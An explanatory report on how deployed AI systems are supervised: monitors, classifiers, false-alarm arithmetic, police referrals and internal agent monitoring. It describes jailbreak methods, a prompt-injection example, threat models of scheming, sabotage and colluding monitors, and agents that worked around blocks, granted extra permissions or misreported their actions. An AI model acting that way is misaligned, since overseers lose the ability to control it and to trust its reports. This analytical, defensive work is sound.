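# How deployed AI systems are supervised in practice, and how they fail in real use

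## Who supervises an AI system once it is in use, and at what points?

Supervision of a deployed AI system is what people do to watch, restrict and review it while it does real work. Before release, developers train the model, which shapes how it tends to behave, and then test it. But they test in controlled settings, and a model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards institute NIST). Some failures therefore appear only once people have come to rely on the system.

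The developer, the operator and the user share the work of supervising an AI system in use. The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude. The operator is an organisation, such as a bank or an online shop, that builds a product on a model or uses one in its own work. The user is the person who talks to the system or gives it a task. Some systems only converse, while others, called agents, can also use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. Each action taken through a tool is a tool call.

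### What counts as deployment

Rao and colleagues treat deployment as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation". Laws define it in different ways. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Under it, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for fifty chosen customers therefore counts as deployment, but lending the same model to outside testers does not. The definition also excludes a developer's use of its own models, though large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months.

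EU law is broader. Under the EU AI Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*), "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act also uses terms differently: its "deployer" is roughly the operator described above, while its "operator" also includes developers, importers and distributors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a review of several legal frameworks, found that some explicitly count a company's own use as deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that even "placing on the market" could cover a company giving its own staff access, though it concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words.

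For supervision, it is useful to define "in use" broadly enough to include use inside the developer's own company. A model can write code or handle data there before any customer uses it. The developer is then also the operator and the user, and no outsider is in a position to notice a mistake.

### Following one refund

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $60 back. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for companies that build such agents, uses refunds as a recurring example, and its advice covers most of the operator's part in supervising the agent.

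Much of the supervision happens before the customer types anything. The developer has trained the model and set rules on what operators like the shop may do with it. The shop has written the agent's instructions and chosen its tools. OpenAI advises operators to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A tool that looks up orders would rate low, and one that issues refunds would rate higher. The shop can then decide what each rating triggers, such as a pause for a further check or a referral to a member of staff.

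The shop can screen the message when it arrives. In OpenAI's example, a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000. The text goes through classifiers (automated filters that separate safe messages from suspect ones), a moderation service, and fixed rules such as length limits and blocklists. A message that fails gets a brief refusal and never reaches the refund tool.

The shop's software then sends the kettle message to the developer's servers, along with the agent's instructions and list of tools. The developer can monitor this exchange and run its own classifiers on the request and the reply. The model answers with a tool call to look up the order. The shop's software does the lookup and sends back the result in a new request, and the model answers with another tool call, to refund $60. This call is only text naming a tool and an amount, and no money moves unless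 the shop's software executes it. The shop controls the step between the proposed call and its execution, which is probably the best point in the sequence for a check.

Afterwards, all three can review what happened. The shop can check its logs and accounts, the developer can check whatever traffic it keeps, and the customer can check a bank statement and complain.

None of them sees everything. The developer sees requests from many customers but little of the context around each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that passed through the company's public programming interface. The researchers had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. They also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, or see any later review by the customer. In the kettle case, the lookup and the refund may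 look to the developer like two unrelated requests, and it will not learn whether a clerk stopped the payment. The study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but this is an upper bound because Claude made those judgements and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic sees far more when it is also the operator, as with its own coding agent, Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish.

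The shop sees the whole exchange, but not how the developer trained the model or what the same model got wrong at another shop last week. Practitioners NIST consulted complained of similar gaps. The shop may not even know which model replied. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested one version of Claude for a series of safety checks and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the record of each call.

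The customer sees the least of the three. They see a chat window and, later, their bank statement, but not the instructions, filters or tool calls. Yet only the customer knows whether the kettle was broken. Users of some other products see more. Claude Code, for instance, by default prompts its user to approve each action.

### Prevention, detection and response

The shop can prevent large wrong refunds, whatever the model does, by giving its agent no means of refunding more than $100. If it allows larger refunds, it can run a monitor to detect wrong ones. A monitor is a program that reads what the agent did and flags what looks wrong. People can then respond by reversing the payment, narrowing the agent's permissions or switching the agent off. Detection is of little use without a response, and some actions can't be reversed.

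A real-time monitor checks an action before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm as well as detect it. However, the check adds delay, and every false alarm holds up an honest customer. An offline monitor reviews the record afterwards, so it can be slower and more thorough. It can also compare sessions, which is how a shop would find a customer who claims a refund for a broken kettle every week, though only after the refunds have been paid.

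Some products blur the distinction between preventing an action and recording it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks by default run alongside the agent and interrupt it when they find a violation. This saves time, but a quick tool call, such as one that issues a refund, could finish before a slow check does, and the check would then only record the violation. To prevent the refund, the operator has to make it wait for the check. Other actions can proceed without waiting if they are reversible, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible.

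### The arithmetic of rare events

Most sessions with most systems are harmless, which makes harmful ones harder to detect than a monitor's headline accuracy suggests. Suppose a hypothetical company handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor produces 80 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 126 is real. It also misses 20 harmful sessions.

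In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are true is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny compared with *f*, most alerts are false. The table shows variations on the example, again with invented numbers and each with 10 million sessions.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
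|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful sessions, 80% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Same, but the monitor catches every harmful session | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Same as the first row, but 0.01% false alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| A common failure: 100,000 harmful sessions | 80,000 | 9,900 | 89% |
| A test set in which half the sessions are harmful | 4,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold helps the reviewers far more than a perfect catch rate, which barely helps them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly argued that the false alarm rate limits software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. The last row shows why a monitor can look superb in testing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does,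 so a score that depends on the share of flags that are correct is a poor guide to performance in deployment. It also identifies a minimum false alarm rate that no tuning can lower. If a monitor rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless session in a thousand, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 0.1% of harmless sessions.

At five minutes each (also an invented figure), 10,080 alerts take 840 hours to review. A reviewer who gets through 96 a day will see about three real cases every four days, and one who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time. The share of real cases can be even lower in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large environment in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. In *An AI-Based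 Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day could not tell a quiet day from a badly calibrated system, and they went back to inspecting the data by hand.

Monitoring is still useful for more common failures. If a failure occurs in one session in a hundred, the same monitor's alerts are mostly right, but rare and serious failures are hard to find among the false alarms.

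### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

To reduce false alerts, operators can add a second monitor that checks the first one's alerts before they reach reviewers. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it passes on 64 of the 80 true alerts and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones, few enough for a person to read. However, 16 more real cases are missed. Operators can also let either of two checks block an action on its own. A harmful action then gets through only if both checks miss it, but the false alarms from both add up.

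Engineers call such stacking defence in depth. Its appeal is that miss rates multiply when checks fail independently. If two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, then 20% of 20%, or 4%, gets through. If they miss exactly the same actions, 20% gets through and the second check adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

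Yang measured where real checks fall between those two extremes, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Some checks were AI judges, which are language models that read a proposed action and give a verdict. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

- Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions should have missed 1.1% together, had they been independent. They missed 5.2%.
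- The rules missed 13.4% alone. Paired with a judge that missed 10.5%, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

The overlap between the two judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 20% would together miss about 11%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Improving one check did not necessarily improve the whole stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but at least one of the judges was already catching each additional action. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the checks, and the rules alone missed 52.9% of one set of unfamiliar actions, so Yang's result does not justify trusting rules plus a judge against an attacker.

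AI checks fail together partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Language models have more in common than those programmers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies, which suggests that better models may not fix the problem. The study used exam questions, not agent actions, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*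 (2026) also found correlated errors among models that judged the same claims as true or false. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers made the checks more accurate but no more independent.

Checks can also miss the same problem because they rely on the same information, however they are designed. In the refund case, every filter and judge reads the same chat, and none of them can examine the kettle itself. A clerk who approves whatever the monitor has passed adds no independent check.

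### When the model is the adversary

So far the misses have been accidents or the work of an outsider. Researchers also worry about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend. They have developed threat models that explain how this could lead to harm, though the evidence for them is a separate matter. In scheming, a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply. In sabotage, it deliberately damages its work or the systems it is responsible for, for instance by planting a flaw in code it writes. In collusion, agents that ought to check one another cooperate to hide something, deliberately defeating layered safeguards. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. California law addresses part of this list by treating a model's deception of its developer to subvert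 controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

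## How do developers watch and restrict what customers do with their models?

Some customers want help with a weapon, a break-in or an act of violence. Developers set terms of use and may check a customer's identity before the customer sends anything. Classifiers then filter requests and answers, and staff review suspicious accounts, which they may ban or report to the police.

### Terms of use, age checks and vetted access

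Customers must accept the developer's terms before they can use its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarises several of the company's terms. Customers may not use Claude to develop competing models. Only adults may use the Claude.ai chat service, and companies that serve minors must meet extra requirements. The developer alone writes these terms, and they do little to stop a customer who is willing to break them.

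Some checks concern who the customer is. OpenAI predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18 and gives them a more restricted version. Adults the system mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI gave no figure for such mistakes when it described the system in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a news site's summary of the company's post.

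Developers can also loosen restrictions for customers they have vetted. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to everyone but has classifiers that restrict work on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has some of those restrictions lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners, which were initially organisations that defend critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept this split for the next versions in September. Separate programmes give verified security and life-science professionals looser safeguards on some models.

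Vetting customers helps because developers often can't tell the purpose of a request from the request alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may therefore ask for the same thing, and the developer must know who is asking to serve only the researcher. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and a capable researcher without a well-known employer may struggle to prove their good faith.

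### How a classifier decides

Anthropic's earlier classifiers read prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited this by making each look harmless on its own. They could scatter a forbidden question through computer code in the prompt, and tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing.

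This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the researchers split the job into two fully automated stages. A cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the customer never notices them. In the final version, it is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces text. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model reads the text and gives its own score. The system blocks the exchange when a weighted average of the two scores passes a threshold.

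Errors also overlapped less between the probe and a text-reading classifier than between two text-reading classifiers. Pairing the two kinds therefore avoids some of the shared blind spots that make a second check add so little.

### Error rates and costs

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%, or 5,000 in 10 million exchanges.

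To test for misses, they had people try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious success if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost, relative to the older classifiers | Serious successes | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
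| Older pair (prompt and answer read separately) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. The gain in security is less certain, because the 198,000 attempts produced one success and would have produced only about four at the older system's rate. Skilled testers outside the main programme also broke the two-stage version that lacked the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Attacks that get through tend to make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

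Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than weapons requests, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads only the prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with Gemini itself used as a judge. They set the probe's threshold so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

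| Test data | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests wrongly flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Single questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Harmful requests missed* | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

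The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. The best compromise was to run the probe on every prompt and the judge only on the roughly 8% where the probe's result was uncertain. This gave slightly fewer errors than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now run on Gemini.

The last row matters most to anyone relying on such a filter against a determined attacker. The disguises came from a single request to a language model, with no repeated attempts to find what works, yet they got past the probe more than 40% of the time. The researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. At the rate in the first row, 10 million coding requests would produce 70,000 false alarms, so the automatic response to a flag matters a great deal.

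### Fable 5 and its visible fallback

Anthropic had restricted its first model of this class to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Its main safeguard was to have a weaker model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8) answer when a classifier fires. Anthropic's apps make this switch automatically and tell the user. Operators that use the programming interface receive a refusal with a category of reason by default, but can arrange for the weaker model to answer. The user can accept the weaker answer, rephrase the question or apply for vetted access.

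Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers with an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that tried to get other models to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition with rewards for successful attacks, about 100,000 attempts produced no method that worked across tasks. However, the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 protected by similar classifiers, not Fable 5. They also had no API access, which would have let them automate their attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

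Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours they had a method for getting answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for a whole long task. Their result is probably a better guide than the competition to what a skilled attacker can do. The classifiers can also be slow to react. On a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

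Anthropic accepted many false alarms in exchange. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and users complained. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

The published figures don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers flagged. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions on average fell back to the weaker model, according to SecurityBrief Asia, but that includes requests the classifiers were right to flag. According to the system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless test prompts sent through the programming interface, but those prompts covered the general usage policy, and a prompt that the weaker model answered would presumably not count as refused.

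In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on narrower rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous requests, but gave no figure for how many it misses.

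### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic at first handled requests differently if they were about developing frontier AI models, for instance about the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without telling the customer. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage of its system card that described this, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the original.

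Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The safeguard drew strong criticism. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, told followers he was appalled to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would widen its lead by continuing to use its best model for the same research. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on 11 June, and flagged requests on this topic now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do.

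In a second post, Willison (2026) quoted the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and so cause fewer false alarms. The explanation has some merit, since a visible fallback lets an attacker see which wording failed. But honest customers cannot notice or contest a false alarm when the safeguard is hidden. An operator that got poor answers might have blamed its own instructions and spent days rewriting them.

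The restriction remains in place but is still disputed. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended Anthropic's right to refuse such work, while Willison wanted the company to drop this category.

### What the developer can see and keep

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a customer who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. Developers need stored records to catch this. Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Business customers with confidential data have reason to dislike this requirement.

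Developers can also look for patterns without staff reading individual chats. In Anthropic's Clio system, for example, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few people. Analysts see the size and a description of each remaining group. They may discover a kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect, such as many accounts producing the same spam. The method is much less suited to finding one dangerous person, because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides anyone who acts alone.

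Developers see least when people use a model through another company's product. They often can't tell which of that company's (the operator's) users wrote a request, so they can't easily check that person's age or ban them alone, and banning the operator would cut off all its other users. When Anthropic assessed whether its model might undermine the work of other organisations, it rated its monitoring of those organisations as only a weak protection and relied partly on the operators to notice serious trouble.

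Stored chats are also subject to legal demands. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. Such requests nearly doubled to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### From a flagged chat to the police

People make the most serious decisions, which concern whole accounts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes how OpenAI's automated systems send conversations to human reviewers when they detect that someone may be planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban the account, and can report the person to the police if they see an imminent threat. A banned user's main recourse is to appeal to the same company. A report to the police is harder to undo because the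 user may first learn of it when officers arrive.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over possible violent intentions. Reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person, aged 18, killed two family members at home and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, as DW reported. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

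OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, saying that the company's threshold for a referral was credible and imminent planning and that its reviewers had not found any in what they could see. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an account by a law firm critical of OpenAI, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leadership decided against it. British Columbia makes a similar allegation, which no court has tested, in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026.

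OpenAI detected the attacker's first account but failed to respond adequately. The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time before they refer someone, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She said the work with experts began "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the attack. If so, the company could have checked its earlier bans against the new criteria, but she mentioned no such review. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users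 and regular reviews of the thresholds for automatically flagging an account.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that it could temporarily pause the user's account after repeated cases. It also reported making more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of that year.

### How low should the threshold be?

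The first argument for a lower reporting threshold is that a missed threat can end in deaths, as it did in Tumbler Ridge, where eight people were killed. A chatbot's developer may be the only one who has read what a future attacker wrote. Few people state a target and a date, so a rule that requires both will miss most plans. Banning a person doesn't reduce the danger if they open another account or switch to another company's product. The police can also combine a report with information the developer doesn't have, such as earlier complaints or access to guns.

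The case against referring users to the police rests largely on attackers being rare. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence because of the news, in fiction, or out of fear and anger. If a service had 500 million users and wrongly referred one in 100,000 (both numbers are invented), the police would visit 5,000 innocent people. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that unannounced visits by officers could distress young people. Users who know that a chat may bring the police may stop confiding violent thoughts, even if they would have accepted help. A voluntary referral also gives the state private conversations without the legal process that a government request normally involves.

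Canadian and American law offer little guidance so far. British Columbia's suit relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling on a psychotherapist's duty to warn. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The analogy is imperfect because a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger and, unlike a therapist, doesn't know the person and can't ask further questions.

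The arithmetic is a reason to avoid automatic referrals, but not a reason to reject a lower threshold for careful human review. Reviewers had already seen the June 2025 account, and some reportedly wanted to call the police, so OpenAI could have referred it without screening anyone else's chats. People outside the company don't know how many similar accounts reviewers see, or how many belong to people who pose no danger. OpenAI has not said what the police found after its about 200 referrals, and without those outcomes nobody can tell whether the new threshold is too low or still too high. The company plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027.

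## How do AI companies supervise the agents they use themselves?

AI companies use their own models as agents that write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs. Because the company runs the whole system, its monitors can read everything an agent does. They can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Internal agents need this closer watch because they can do more damage than a customer's agents. They often run on models that the public doesn't have. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use it only internally. Internal agents also have access to more sensitive systems. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding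 agents can use some company systems, read the code and documentation behind safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards. Companies may also relax as models improve. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, Anthropic wrote that it often gave the model more freedom and less human attention than previous models because it had proved reliable. An internal model also has no outside users to complain or post online when it behaves strangely.

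Labeling traffic as internal can remove a safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, because their traffic carried an internal-use flag. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and answers without this protection, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. The flag also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have caught, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

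OpenAI and Anthropic have described their internal monitoring in some detail, but Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable figures. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Meta has disclosed that its models reached real organisations' systems during tests, but this reveals little about how the company monitors agents in everyday work.

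### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and worked offline, after each session had ended. Tarre gives the steps:

1. The monitor reads the whole session, including the instructions, the messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results.
2. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.
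3. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and alerts staff.
4. Safety and security staff investigate the more serious cases. They see only sessions that the monitor has flagged, which gives employees some privacy.

The 30 minutes is the time until people get an alert, so they may finish their review much later. OpenAI said a faster monitor might eventually check actions before they take effect.

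OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Over five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

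A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. The monitor flags at most one session in 20,000, far below the false alarm rates that overwhelm reviewers in other settings. But a monitor can also have a low alert rate because it misses things, and OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much this one misses in real traffic. It caught everything that employees had separately reported, plus cases they had not, but matching their reports is a fairly easy test because employees tend to report what is easy to notice. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

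Most of the cases it found involved agents working around restrictions to finish a task. One agent was denied access, tried several ways around the block and eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI discovered that its instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting them made such cases less frequent but did not end them. The company said it had seen no sign of agents pursuing aims beyond the assigned task, such as self-preservation.

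### Can a model watch its own kind?

People monitor a model because they don't fully trust it, but the monitor in this case was a similar model. A reader of OpenAI's announcement objected that a scheming model might choose not to report another copy of itself. If so, five months without a top-level alert could mean either that the agents were harmless or that the monitor was withholding reports about them.

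One of the researchers behind the monitor replied that collusion was a real concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. The researcher thought the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring for now. Several monitors, including older models, read each session. The main problem so far was agents fixated on completing their task, or on appearing to complete it.

The reply is reasonable for the failures OpenAI has seen, since there is no obvious reason a monitor would protect an agent that cut corners on somebody's code. It is much weaker against scheming. Using older models as monitors may help, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

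Anthropic has tested directly for collusion, but only on a small scale. It set up scenarios in which a misaligned model acting as monitor might want to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. But a model invented the scenarios, another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic doubted that the scenarios were realistic. Its staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had graded during training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the grades, which is a better check because a colluding grader can't influence the selection. They found few important problems that the graders had missed, and no sign of deliberate tampering.

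### How Anthropic samples its agents' work

Anthropic's offline monitoring uses two models, both of them older than the models they mainly monitor. The first reads only the model's response at a given step, including its reasoning. The second also reads the prompt, which normally contains the session so far. The table shows their coverage as of the August 2026 report, according to ai.rud.is's summary. The table applies to most, but not all, employees.

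| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response | All |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from the most common coding-agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
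| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads anything the first one flags.

Checking a quarter of the tool calls covers more than a quarter of the work, because the monitor's prompt for each call includes what came before it. If a session has ten tool calls and each has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor checks at least one of them 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a 0.2% sampling rate, it would check at least one step of a 100-step session only 18% of the time. It can also miss whatever happens after the last step it samples.

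The monitors check for deception, sabotage, serious departures from what the user wanted, and attempts to weaken security or avoid being watched. In April each flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. That is far too much for people to review, so a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week.

The filter discards some real cases too. Anthropic hid five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage passed neither on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to prioritise catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that quotes the August report at length, the filter cut false alarms by a factor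 of about 185 but lost most of the true cases in two of the tests.

Monitoring can catch problems that testing before release misses. Anthropic trained a model that would insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's usual audit for hidden misbehaviour missed the problem, but its monitoring caught it.

### How often do the agents misbehave?

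The most detailed published rates are for Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes part of that model's system card, reports Anthropic's monitoring findings as shares of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a session can contain hundreds.

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% |
| Giving a helper agent extra permissions | Under 0.01% |
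| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
| Moving data without authorisation | Under 0.0002% |

Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions, deliberate underperformance or long-running strategic deception. Most of the dishonesty it observed involved Mythos Preview misreporting excessive actions it had taken to get past an obstacle, or trying to make them harder to notice. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, though staff were already using those versions extensively.

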